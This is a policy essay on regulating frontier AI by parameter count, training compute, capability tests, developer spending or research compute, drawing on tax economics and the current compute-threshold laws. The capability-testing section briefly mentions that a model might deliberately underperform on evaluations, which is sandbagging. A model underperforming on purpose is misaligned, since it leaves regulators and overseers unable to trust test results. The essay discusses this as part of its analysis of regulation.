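Many taxes and regulations target a proxy for harm. The damage from sulphur dioxide depends on the weather and on how many people live nearby, but American rules are based only on the quantity a plant emits. Second-hand smoke does more harm indoors than outdoors, but the cigarette tax is the same wherever people smoke. Economists have worked out how much such mismatches cost and how people change their behaviour to pay less tax. Both findings matter for the fourth premise, that the fee deters developers and they can't avoid it.

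### How much of the benefit a proxy captures

An ideal tax charges each product for exactly the harm it does. A government that must base its tax on a proxy can instead fit a straight line relating harm to the proxy, and charge each product for the harm the line predicts. Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues (2020), in *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies*, prove that under certain conditions this is the best such a government can do. Under those conditions, the line's R², the share of the variation in harm that the proxy explains, equals the share of the ideal tax's benefit that the proxy tax captures, with both benefits measured against a flat tax equal to the average harm.

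Suppose developers train four kinds of model, whose expected harm is known:

| Size | Harm per model | Best tax based on size | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | $10 million | $15 million | +$5 million |
| 200 billion | $40 million | $25 million | −$15 million |
| 300 billion | $20 million | $35 million | +$15 million |
| 400 billion | $50 million | $45 million | −$5 million |

The loss from a wrong tax grows with the square of the error. If a tax is too low, developers train some models that do more harm than they are worth. Doubling the error doubles both the number of these models and the average loss on each, so the total loss quadruples. In the example, the squared errors of the size tax add up to 500. A flat tax of $30 million would have errors of 20, 10, 10 and 20, whose squares add up to 1,000, while the ideal tax would have no errors. The size tax therefore achieves half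 the possible improvement over the flat tax, and R² is 0.5.

Real proxies vary widely in accuracy. Jacobsen and colleagues compared cars' fuel consumption per mile with their lifetime carbon emissions and found an R² of only 0.29, because some car models last much longer than others. When they compared an outdated laboratory test of fuel economy with its more accurate replacement, R² was above 0.97.

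The result is hard to apply to rare catastrophes because a single product can largely determine R². If the 200-billion-parameter model in the example did $1 billion of expected harm instead of $40 million, R² would drop to 0.05 and the best line would slope downwards, so the tax would be lower on larger models. If the largest model did the $1 billion of harm instead, R² would be 0.61. To tell which case is closer to the truth, the government would have to know which models are catastrophic, and then it wouldn't need the proxy. The earlier correlations between size and test scores can't be used in place of this R², because test scores measure ability, not harm.

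Some of the conditions are also unrealistic for AI. The harm from one more model of a given kind must not depend on the tax, which rules out dangers that depend on what other developers have already built. Demand must change linearly with the tax, which is a reasonable approximation for small taxes but not for a fee meant to stop a project. The errors in the tax must be unrelated to how easily buyers switch between products. If buyers mostly switch between products with similar values of the proxy, R² overstates the benefit. Finally, Jacobsen and colleagues assume that technology doesn't change and that products neither enter nor leave the market, so their theory doesn't cover a developer who redesigns a model to make it smaller.

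### A price or a cap

A government that accepts size as its measure could also set a limit instead of a fee. The standard comparison of the two comes from the economist Martin Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). With a tax, the government knows what developers will pay for each extra parameter but not how far they will cut back. With a cap, it knows how far they will cut back but not what that will cost them. Weitzman calculates the advantage of the tax over the cap as

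Δ ≈ σ²B″/(2C″²) + σ²/(2C″)

Applied to AI, the symbols have these meanings:

- C″ is how fast the cost of each further cut rises as developers cut back more.
- B″ is how fast the benefit of each further cut changes. It is negative, because the first cuts do the most good.
- σ² is the government's uncertainty (the variance) about the cost of a further cut.

The tax is better when Δ is positive, that is, when C″ is larger than the absolute value of B″. Take σ² = 4 and C″ = 2, in arbitrary units. If B″ is −1, the formula gives −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, so the tax is better. If B″ is −10, it gives −5 + 1 = −4, so the cap is clearly better. A large negative B″ means that a small shortfall does great damage. Weitzman's example is a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights. Offering airlines a price per flight might bring too few planes, so it is better to order the flights, even if some airlines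 could have provided them more cheaply than others.

If danger rises sharply at a particular model size, N*, and the government knows where N* is, it should forbid models that large rather than tax them. Making a model slightly larger does no harm just below N*, but the harm just above N* is enormous, and a tax might be set slightly too low to keep developers from crossing it.

Kaplow and Shavell (2002) argue in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation* that Weitzman handicaps the tax unnecessarily by allowing only a fixed rate. A tax can rise steeply where harm does. A cap amounts to one possible tax schedule, and there is no reason to expect that schedule to match the harm. Weitzman acknowledged that fuller schedules were possible but considered only single prices and quantities because they are simple and familiar. Kaplow and Shavell reply that taxpayers already use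 a schedule when they look up their income tax in a table.

Their argument also applies when the harm is uncertain. Suppose the fee at each model size equals the expected harm, which is the possible damage multiplied by its probability. A developer that minimises its own costs plus the fee is then minimising its own costs plus the expected harm, which is what the government wants. The government can set this fee without knowing the developer's costs.

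This changes the case for a cap, because uncertainty about N* smooths the curve. Suppose a model does $1 trillion of damage if it reaches N* and none otherwise. With the same distribution for N* as in the previous section (a median of M and a standard deviation of σ orders of magnitude, which is not the σ in Weitzman's formula), the fee that Kaplow and Shavell recommend would be:

| Size of model | If σ = 0.3 | If σ = 1 |
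|---|---|---|
| M/100 | $13 | $23 billion |
| M/10 | $0.4 billion | $160 billion |
| M/2 | $160 billion | $380 billion |
| M | $500 billion | $500 billion |
| 10 × M | $1 trillion | $840 billion |

The schedule is close to a cap when the government has a good estimate of N*, but when the estimate is poor, the tax rises gradually with size and is already $23 billion for a model one hundredth of the estimated size. The steep schedules that some supporters of a size tax want therefore make sense only if the government has a good estimate, which agrees with the tolerance calculations.

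The fee also depends on the possible loss. If the damage were $100 trillion, every figure in the table would be a hundred times higher, and with σ = 1 the fee for even the smallest model would be $2.3 trillion. For a danger on the scale of human extinction, a tax equal to expected harm amounts to a ban on all models with more than a tiny chance of causing it.

Kaplow and Shavell also argue for taxes on the grounds that a government that has to use a simple fixed rate can watch how firms respond, infer their costs and correct the rate. This works for pollution, which continues for decades, but the argument applies poorly to AI because correcting the rate doesn't help if the first mistake is irreversible.

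### How developers would reduce the bill

Japan's fuel-economy rules are a good test of how firms respond when regulation depends on a secondary characteristic of a product. The targets fall in steps as vehicles get heavier, so a manufacturer can get an easier target by adding enough weight to reach the next step. In *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, Ito and Sallee (2018) found that cars became heavier in response. In an early draft, they estimated that 10% of vehicles were bunched at the weights where the target changes, and that the added weight caused $1,500 of harm to others for each affected car, or $700 million a year in total.

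A tax on size would push developers towards smaller models, and an exemption for small models would produce a cluster just below the threshold. The tax could still work if the smaller models were less dangerous, but developers have several ways to reduce a model's size while keeping much of its ability.

**More data.** The corrected scaling law from Besiroglu and colleagues gives several combinations of model size and training text that should match Chinchilla's loss. The table compares the fee on each with the fee on Chinchilla. In all three schedules, the fee rises linearly with the amount of data. The exponential schedule is the one from the tolerance calculations, with N₀ set to Chinchilla's size.

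| Size and training tokens | Linear in size | Quadratic in size | Exponential in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, 1.4 trillion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 35 billion, 3.6 trillion | 129% | 64% | 0.0003% |
| 20 billion, 16 trillion | 327% | 93% | 0.000003% |

The linear fee penalises training a smaller model on more text, because the fee rises in line with compute. The quadratic fee rewards this substitution up to a point, after which the extra text costs more than the smaller size saves. Under the exponential fee, a developer who makes the substitution and spends 29% more on compute avoids almost all of the tax.

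None of these schedules charges for inference compute, so a developer can train a smaller model and let it reason for longer or make more attempts. *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, criticises a proposal that would tax use instead, with a small charge on each request to a language model. He argues that this would favour the most powerful model available, because each request would have to be valuable enough to justify the charge, and that developers might pack more work into each request. If a government taxes use at all, he wants the charge to be proportional to compute.

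One commenter on Sammet and Wale's proposal says that a developer could break a large model into components and combine them afterwards. For ten models with 100 billion parameters, each trained on the full dataset, the developer would pay the same linear fee as for one model with a trillion, but only a tenth as much under the quadratic schedule. Another participant doubts that anyone could build AGI this way, since a network may need to be large during training to learn very complex functions. The doubt about training is fair, but a finished system can still divide a long task among several models, and some dangerous tasks may divide well.

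A developer can't lower a fee that is linear in data by splitting training into stages. At one unit per terabyte, training a model on 10 TB costs 10 units in fees, whether in a single run or in ten runs of 1 TB each. If the fee instead rises with the square of the data, a single run costs 10² = 100 units, but ten runs that are each taxed as a new model cost 1 unit each, or 10 in total. Sammet and Wale's formula removes this saving by charging each stage the difference between the fee on all the data used so far and the fee on the data used before that stage. The ten stages then cost 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19 units, which add up to 100, provided that the tax office knows the model's history.

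Even if a fee is linear in training data, a developer can lower it by training a small network first, then adding parameters and continuing. Suppose a model trains on 9 TB with 100 billion parameters, then grows to a trillion and trains on one more terabyte. Sammet and Wale's formula applies the final size only to the last stage, so the total linear fee is 81% lower than for a model with a trillion parameters throughout, and the quadratic fee is 89% lower. This reduction would be reasonable under a tax on compute, because the early training takes less compute, but it is a loophole in a tax on size. However, an enlarged model may well turn out worse than one that was large from the start.

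Mowshowitz nevertheless wants a tax on training runs that rises faster than their size. He thinks the greatest danger is scaling up training too far, and that a steep tax would leave people free to use smaller models for ordinary work. He also expects developers' attempts to avoid this tax to be safer than the behaviour a tax on use would encourage. The objection to a steep tax is that it leaves little room for error and makes it more profitable to divide a system into parts.

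Mowshowitz's version is harder to avoid than a steep tax on size alone, because he would also raise the fee faster than proportionally with compute and data. A developer who replaced parameters with more text would pay more for the text. If the fee rose with the square of compute, it would be 65% higher for the 35-billion-parameter substitute for Chinchilla than for Chinchilla itself. Replacing one large model with ten small ones would still cut the total fee to a tenth. Mowshowitz doesn't propose a rate or say how fast the fee should rise.

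### Moving abroad

A developer can also train the same large model in a country without the tax. One critic of Sammet and Wale points out that a global carbon tax has never been adopted, and that a company could rent computers in a more permissive country. A higher fee makes it worth spending more on moving, so a fee high enough to stop the richest developers would also make an expensive move worthwhile.

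Another commenter, who supports the tax, replies that training is easier to police than carbon emissions because it happens in a few large data centres. Mowshowitz, another supporter, adds that a government can also check whether anyone paid tax on the finished model. A country with a large market could then bar untaxed models. This would put pressure on companies that want customers there, but not on a foreign military or on a company that uses its best model only internally.

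A lasting solution would need an agreement between countries, which uncertainty about N* makes harder to reach. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, studied a similar problem with 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip contributed earned each group member €0.05. If the group contributed too few chips, each member lost a larger sum. Before deciding, the students could announce non-binding proposals and pledges.

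When everyone knew that the group needed 150 chips, 18 of 20 groups reached the target. Half of those 20 groups didn't know exactly how much they would lose by missing it, and this made no difference. When the target could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, 16 of 20 groups contributed so little that failure was certain. The other four had at least an 80% chance of failing, and all four failed. Students facing an uncertain target proposed higher group contributions, about 167 chips on average, but their groups gave fewer than 80.

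A second experiment with 500 students, which Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, describe, looked for the point at which cooperation breaks down. If the possible targets span R chips, then within that range each extra chip reduces the chance of disaster by 1/R. With a loss of €15, that is worth €15/R to the person who contributes it. An expensive chip costs €1 and returns €0.05, so it is worth buying only if

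15/R ≥ 0.95, or R ≤ 15.8

The results fit this prediction. With a target between 145 and 155, four of ten groups contributed enough to avoid the loss whatever the target turned out to be, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. With a target between 140 and 160, every group failed.

Cooperation can survive more uncertainty about the threshold when the stakes are higher. If each student had stood to lose €95 or more, contributing would have been rational even with the range of 100 to 200. The published estimates of N* differ by orders of magnitude, which looks very bad for a treaty, but governments that feared extinction might still cooperate. They would first have to agree that the danger is real, and there is less agreement on that than there was on the rules of the game. Another experiment, *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, found that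 cooperation suffered most when participants didn't even know the probabilities of the possible thresholds, which is much closer to the situation with N*.

Preventing an AI catastrophe is also harder than the game in one respect. The students' contributions added up, so a generous member could make up for a selfish one. But if a single large model is enough to cause a catastrophe, restraint in nine countries doesn't make up for a training run in the tenth.

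A threshold that moves closer, as N* does when methods improve, creates another problem. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell had 750 people play ten rounds in groups of five. Some groups began with a target between 50 and 150 tokens and learned halfway through that it was really between 145 and 155. These groups contributed more after the warning, but their total contributions were not significantly higher than those of groups that had faced a target between 100 and 200 from the start. Hurlstone and colleagues conclude that such warnings may not be enough to keep groups from crossing the nearer threshold. They also found that uncertainty about the target lowered contributions when the average target was 150 tokens but had no significant effect when it was 100.

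Barrett and Dannenberg recommend treaties that don't rely on fear of the threshold. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries that stay out, so a country is better off joining as long as most others do. A treaty on model size could likewise restrict access to AI chips or markets, provided its members control enough of both.

### A few firms at the frontier

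The most detailed objection posted under Sammet and Wale's proposal is that AI risk builds up differently from pollution. A thousand motorists do about a thousand times as much damage as one, so it makes sense to charge them all the same rate. But the first company to train a new generation of model creates a large risk by advancing the frontier, and companies that later build something similar add less. The commenter argues that once GPT-5 exists, a billion-dollar charge on models as powerful as the original ChatGPT makes no difference to existential risk.

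That is true of old models but much less true of close followers. A company that releases the second model of its kind with open weights may create more opportunities for misuse than the first company did with a closed one. Each developer also brings a separate risk of accidents, since one company's care with a model doesn't make another company careful. The objection is strongest for risks that come from the race between developers, where each advance by the leader pushes the others to go further.

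The commenter also thinks there are too few firms for a tax to work well. Probably fewer than five have a realistic chance of building AGI first, and perhaps 20 could meaningfully advance general AI. It therefore seems more practical to require formal permission from an international body for any model beyond the state of the art.

Weitzman's theory gives this some support. With n firms whose costs are independent, the first term of his formula shrinks to 1/n of its size. In the earlier example with B″ = −10, the advantage of the tax becomes 1 − 5/n. This is −0.25 with four firms, which favours a cap, and +0.75 with 20, which favours a tax. More firms favour a tax because their unexpected responses partly cancel out, and because a tax leaves most of the cutting back to the firms that can do it cheaply.

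But that calculation assumes that the benefit depends on all firms' combined actions. If a single model can cause the catastrophe, one firm's restraint doesn't cancel another's training run, and having more firms makes the tax less reliable. Suppose each firm independently has a 5% chance of deciding that a dangerous model is worth the tax. The chance that at least one firm trains such a model is 23% with five firms and 64% with 20.

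Permits also have a weakness, according to Kaplow and Shavell, because the government has to decide how much to allow without knowing what a refusal would cost the firm or its customers. The price of tradable permits would reveal some of this, since it reflects what firms are willing to pay. But a market with five buyers is easy to manipulate, and the firm that bids the most for a permit to do a dangerous training run isn't necessarily the safest.

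If developers needed individual permission, the government would still need a threshold for who must apply, and it could base that threshold on model size. A mistake in the threshold would do less damage than under a prohibitive tax. If the threshold is too low, the developer of a harmless model has to submit it for examination, whereas a fee of $50 billion would end the project. The government could therefore set the threshold far below its best estimate of N*, which would allow for much more uncertainty than it could with a prohibitive tax.

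## Other things a government could measure

A threshold that only decides which models a government examines doesn't have to use parameter count. Most existing thresholds use training compute. A government could also use the results of capability tests, the size of the developer, or the compute a company spends on all its research. These measures can usefully be compared by how closely each tracks danger, whether anyone can know it before training, how hard it is to avoid, and how fast it goes out of date.

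### Parameter counts in laws and drafts

Lawmakers have mentioned parameter counts, but only alongside other criteria. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly as one with at least "tens of billions of parameters", which could mean 20 billion or 90 billion, but its reporting requirements depended on training compute. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

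The European Union's AI Act refers to size twice. Recital 98, in the preamble, treats a model with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general-purpose, which describes the breadth of its abilities rather than its danger. Annex XIII lists the criteria for deciding that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. These include the number of parameters, the data, the model's capabilities and its number of users. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains that the European Commission can use these criteria to designate a model that is below the Act's training-compute threshold.

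In 2023, the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, proposed a threshold of 80 billion parameters as one of several criteria for strict regulation. Critics objected that the criteria would have covered open models already in use. The threshold would also look odd today because Mistral Small 4, which its developer sells as a small model, has 119 billion parameters.

Heim and Koessler consider parameter count a worse guide to risk than training compute, and easier to evade. Their reasons include two problems described earlier, added experts and parameters deleted after training. They also consider the count largely redundant with compute, because each compute budget has one optimal split between model size and training text. By the Chinchilla rule, for example, 10²⁶ FLOP corresponds to about 910 billion parameters. Many developers ignore that rule, so the count does add some information.

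### The compute lines in December 2026

The American states that regulate the most advanced models have all chosen 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the European figure.

| Law or bill | Line | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | In force |
| California | 10²⁶ FLOP | Signed September 2025, in force |
| New York | 10²⁶ FLOP | Signed December 2025, takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois | 10²⁶ FLOP, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Signed July 2026, takes effect in stages from January 2027 |
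| FRONTIER Act (US House) | 10²⁶ FLOP | Bill, under revision |
| Utah HB 286 | 10²⁶ FLOP, with heavier duties from $500 million in revenue | Failed in 2026 |

Illinois applies a revenue test in addition to its compute threshold. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) explains that any developer over the compute threshold must publish a report when it releases a new model. Only those whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year must also publish a safety framework and pay for an annual independent audit. National Law Review's *Client Alert- Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) says that most of these duties begin in January 2028. From January 2027, companies must file ownership details and may not make false statements about catastrophic risk.

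Federal policy is unsettled. The FRONTIER Act would originally have barred states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that a sponsor's November outline would leave stricter state laws in force. Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says the shape of any AI legislation is still unclear. A recent executive order by President Trump sets up a voluntary scheme for "frontier models" without a compute figure. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that the order leaves the definition to the director of the National Security Agency.

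Which models a compute threshold covers depends on what counts as training. The EU counts cumulative compute, and a recital to the Act includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, because other companies repeatedly modify published models and would have to recalculate each time. This choice could determine whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro exceeds the EU threshold. Its main run took about 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is under the threshold. If post-training made up 10 to 20% of the total, the range industry observers gave in 2025, the total would be 1.04 to 1.18 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over it. GLM-5.2 would probably stay below the threshold either way.

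### Training compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler consider training compute, though crude, the best available way to pick out models that deserve a closer look. A developer can estimate it from the planned design and the amount of data before spending money on training. The provider of the computers can check the estimate without seeing the model or the data. If training methods stay the same, a developer who cuts compute to stay under a regulatory threshold usually ends up with a less capable model, which is what the regulator wants.

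Heim and Koessler's main principle is that cruder measures should trigger lighter and more reversible duties. A developer whose model crosses a compute threshold should have to notify the government and test the model, and the test results should then determine which safeguards the developer needs. The AI Act partly follows this principle, since a developer over the threshold can try to show that its model poses no systemic risk. Heim and Koessler point to a similar filter in the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess the risks they create.

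The computer scientist Sara Hooker thinks fixed compute thresholds are short-sighted. According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), she argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute doesn't always mean more risk, partly because a model's abilities also depend on how people run it. A threshold written into law would soon stop separating dangerous models from harmless ones. Heim and Koessler reply that she overlooks the limited role they give the threshold.

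Heim and Koessler wrote that improvements after the main training run were unlikely to let models skip several generations of scaling. Shortly afterward, in September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) notes that o1-mini beat many leading models at mathematics and programming, though it was almost certainly trained with well under 10²⁶ FLOP.

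The episode supports Hooker's account of what compute can predict. It also shows that a filter can miss a dangerous model that stays below the threshold, because nothing prompts the regulator to test it. This doesn't refute the case for a filter.

Ansari lists four ways to stay under a compute threshold, drawn from work by Pistillo and Villalobos. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, enlarge a trained model, or spend more compute on running the model, which needs no extra training. Developers can also misreport. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Ansari finds that the American, European and British schemes had no independent technical means of checking the figures developers report. Software can recognise AI training from a computing cluster's power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, but nobody has tested it systematically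 against operators who try to disguise the work. Tamper-resistant meters on the chips themselves would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

A single compute threshold for all models also works poorly for biology. Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of the general one. Heim and Koessler aren't sure that such a threshold makes sense. Specialised biological tools typically need about a hundred times less compute than general models, so a threshold low enough to include them would cover many developers. The tools' abilities also depend more on data quality.

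### Testing what a model can do

Capability tests come closest to measuring what a government wants to know. ExploitBench distinguished GLM-5.2 from Claude Mythos Preview when science and mathematics exams barely did. But Heim and Koessler rate the link between tested capabilities and risk as only "medium to high", because harm depends on more than a model's abilities.

Tests of a model's abilities come too late for a tax meant to prevent training. Nobody can test a model before its training begins, and Heim and Koessler consider forecasts of a model's abilities highly unreliable. A fee based on test results would fall due after the developer had paid for training and had the model on its computers. Testing at intervals during training would help, but Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that this is when a model's abilities are hardest to establish.

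Tests are also easy to manipulate. A developer can choose favourable tests or train a model to do badly on the relevant ones, and a model might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if discovering a dangerous ability brings regulation, developers have a reason not to look for one. That would be a serious loss, because much of what the public knows about these dangers comes from developers' own research. Using a separate measure, such as compute, to decide which models must be tested removes part of this incentive, because the developer has to run the tests whatever they might show.

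Effective compute is meant to combine the two approaches by adjusting training compute for better methods. If methods become ten times as efficient, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP counts as 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute. A threshold set in effective compute would keep up with algorithmic progress automatically, provided that regulators could measure that progress. After two years, the adjustment would be a factor of 9 if efficiency grew threefold a year, and 3,600 if it grew sixtyfold a year. Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use effective compute for now.

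### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to developers. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one.

They argue that AI developers are more like banks than drug manufacturers. A manufacturer rarely does anything that makes a medicine more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators approve drugs product by product. A failure elsewhere in a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so many rules for banks apply to the whole institution. A foreign government might steal an AI developer's unpublished training method, or an employee might sabotage its safety systems, and no measurement of a particular model would reveal either danger.

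This approach also avoids having to decide what counts as a new model. Developers constantly retrain, combine and extend their models. A company covered by the law could instead report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found in anything it was training, storing or selling.

Developer size does better on the four points than one might expect. The developers with the most compute, who have led in dangerous abilities so far, are also among the biggest spenders. Developers set their budgets before training starts. A company could divide its spending among subsidiaries, but banking and labour law already have ways to treat related firms as one, and there are so few firms at the frontier that an attempt would be easy to notice. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect the list of leading companies to change much more slowly than the models, so the threshold would need revising less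 often.

Its main weakness is that it misses smaller developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that if dangerous abilities spread to many firms behind the frontier, regulating the largest firms won't be enough, and they have no good answer for the rest. That may happen soon, given how quickly open-weight models have followed closed ones in their ability to carry out cyberattacks.

Spending is probably a better criterion than revenue. A laboratory with rich investors could train a very capable model without any revenue. In Illinois, it would escape the audits even if it was far over the compute threshold.

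Developer size would be a poor base for a prohibitive tax, because a company would owe the same amount whether it spent its next billion dollars on a dangerous training run or on making its existing models safer.

### Limiting the research itself

A cap on training runs does not stop developers from researching ways to train with less compute, and that research makes the cap obsolete. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, a result that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁴ in two years. The draft treaty described earlier allows runs above 10²⁴ FLOP only by special exception, but a cap at that level would by then permit the same result. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, the same reduction would take a little over four years.

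Barnett and MIRI conclude that a compute cap can last only if governments also restrict the research that erodes it. The arithmetic supports this, since cutting the yearly improvement from tenfold to about threefold would make the cap last roughly twice as long. But governments would then have to control what people investigate and publish, including university researchers who never train a large model.

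felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, thinks such restrictions would be very costly and proposes to limit the computing power available for research. The post puts a company's final training runs at only about a tenth of its research compute, though that figure comes mainly from one estimate for one laboratory in one year. The rest goes on experiments, failed runs and artificial data, and the post argues that most new methods come from this work. The proposal has three layers:

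- a hard cap on the compute each company may use for research and development in a year;
- a progressive tax on research compute below the cap, starting high enough to spare small developers;
- a cap on the compute of any single training run.

Without the cap on single runs, a company could give up its experiments and use all its compute for the year to train one model. If final runs normally take a tenth of the total, that model could use ten times the usual compute and the company would still stay within the yearly cap. A company could earn a larger allowance by showing that it can manage the risks of faster progress.

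The post recommends a lasting slowdown over a short pause because chips and methods keep improving while training is on hold. When a six-month pause ends, developers can do more with the same money than they could before, so progress speeds up for a while and makes up some of the delay. A limit that rises slowly lets developers use these improvements gradually.

Avoidance is a bigger problem here than with single training runs, because research consists of thousands of separate jobs and a company could label some of them as customer use. A regulator could check by subtracting the compute used for customers from the company's total capacity, but a dishonest company could falsify that figure too. The post also concedes that caps on individual companies constrain only the leaders, which lets others catch up, and that published methods spread through the whole field.

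Research compute is also only indirectly linked to danger. It affects how fast dangerous abilities arrive, but doesn't indicate whether a particular model has them. A cap on it, like a tax on training, might do little to slow research that needs only small experiments. If AI systems get better at choosing experiments, the same compute allowance will produce more progress each year.

### The measures side by side

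The ratings in the first three rows come from Heim and Koessler. They didn't rate research compute or a developer's spending, so the last two rows are based on the arguments above.

| Measure | Link to danger | Known before training | Difficulty of avoiding it | Need for updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | Low to medium | Yes | Medium | Medium |
| Training compute | Medium | Yes | High | Medium |
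| Capability tests | Medium to high | No | Low to medium | Medium |
| Developer's spending | Medium, but misses small firms | Yes | Medium to high | Low |
| Research compute | Indirect, through the pace of progress | Yes, from budgets | Low to medium | Medium |

Two of the 2024 ratings now look too favorable to compute as a measure. A compute threshold has become easier to avoid since developers learned to replace training with longer reasoning. The "medium" rating seems too generous for a quantity that may lose nine-tenths of its meaning in a year. Under the square-root rule, a compute threshold also needs larger corrections than a size threshold.

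Compute is still a better filter than parameter count. A compute provider can verify it without access to the model, and a developer can't reduce it by deleting parameters at the end of training. Parameter count has an advantage mainly where stored knowledge matters, or once a model is public and anyone can count its parameters.

### Keeping a line current

The AI Act lets the Commission change the compute threshold by delegated act, which doesn't require reopening the law itself. The Commission is supposed to account for better algorithms and more efficient hardware, but as Ansari notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the Act contains no formula for doing so.

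It isn't clear whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time. Better methods are a reason to lower it, because the same ability takes less compute, but they also bring more small developers over the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. Cheaper chips also bring in more small developers, but they don't reduce the compute needed for a given ability. In 2024, Heim and Koessler put the chip rental for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP at about $70 million. If the price of computing halves every 2.1 years, as they report, the same run will cost about $10 million in 2030. Mondaq cites projections that the number of models over 10²⁶ FLOP will rise from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. One group of researchers has already recommended raising the European threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP.

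A threshold tied to the largest model, as described earlier for parameter counts, would keep the number of regulated models small. It suits a regulator looking for new dangers better than one guarding against known ones. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year while the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold, the ratio of the threshold to the compute needed for that ability grows 50-fold a year.

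Scheduled reductions move the threshold in the right direction, but they depend on a forecast. felipecalerof suggests a schedule that applies unless officials override it, together with automatic triggers that tighten the limits when some measurement passes a set value. The limits could then tighten without a new decision each time, and officials could still correct a bad forecast.

A regulator could use capability tests to correct a threshold on training compute. Every few months, it would test recent models of all sizes, find the one trained with the least compute that passed a test for a given dangerous capability, and set the threshold a fixed factor below that model's compute. Suppose the regulator decided that GLM-5.2's skill at short cyber tasks was the level to worry about. Based on the figures for GLM-5, training GLM-5.2 took roughly 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a tenfold margin would put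 the threshold at 6.8 × 10²³ FLOP. For a distilled model, the regulator would have to add the teacher's training compute.

This method uses evidence instead of a forecast, but the evidence comes from models that already exist. If the model that leads a government to change the threshold has open weights, the government can't recall it. The margin has to be wide enough that the threshold covers the next such model before its release.

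### Why scrutiny needs less precision than prohibition

A government can afford to set its threshold well below the size it considers dangerous only if crossing the threshold costs little. Suppose the threshold catches 20 harmless models, each worth $2 billion to its developer and users. A prohibitive tax would stop all 20, and society would lose $40 billion. Examining each model for $10 million would cost $200 million in total, and all 20 would go ahead. These amounts are invented, but the gap would be large on any realistic figures.

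A low line also lasts longer. If the first estimate of N* was right, a line set at a hundredth of it stays below the true value until the required size has halved more than six times. That takes about 22 months at the fastest measured rate and over eight years at the slowest. But a prohibitive tax at a line that low would stop most of the industry.

The laws in force can use round numbers for their compute thresholds because the duties they impose are light. None of them stops a company from training a model just because the model crosses a threshold. Developers have to publish plans, run tests and report incidents, and a company that does this for a harmless model loses some time and money. A tax can't simply use the same thresholds. Grok-3 exceeds both the European and the American thresholds, but a $50 billion fee for exceeding either would require much better evidence that the model is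 dangerous than its compute total provides.

But testing every model above a low threshold helps only if the tests detect dangerous abilities and someone has the power to stop the release or the rest of the training when they do. Using the threshold to choose which models to test, rather than which to tax, therefore shifts much of the need for precision from the threshold to the tests, where a regulator at least has a real model to examine.

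Staffing also limits how low the threshold can be. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that governments have few people with the necessary expertise, and that covering many models diverts them from the ones that matter most. A regulator able to examine 30 models a year thoroughly would do worse with 200, even if each developer could easily afford the examination.
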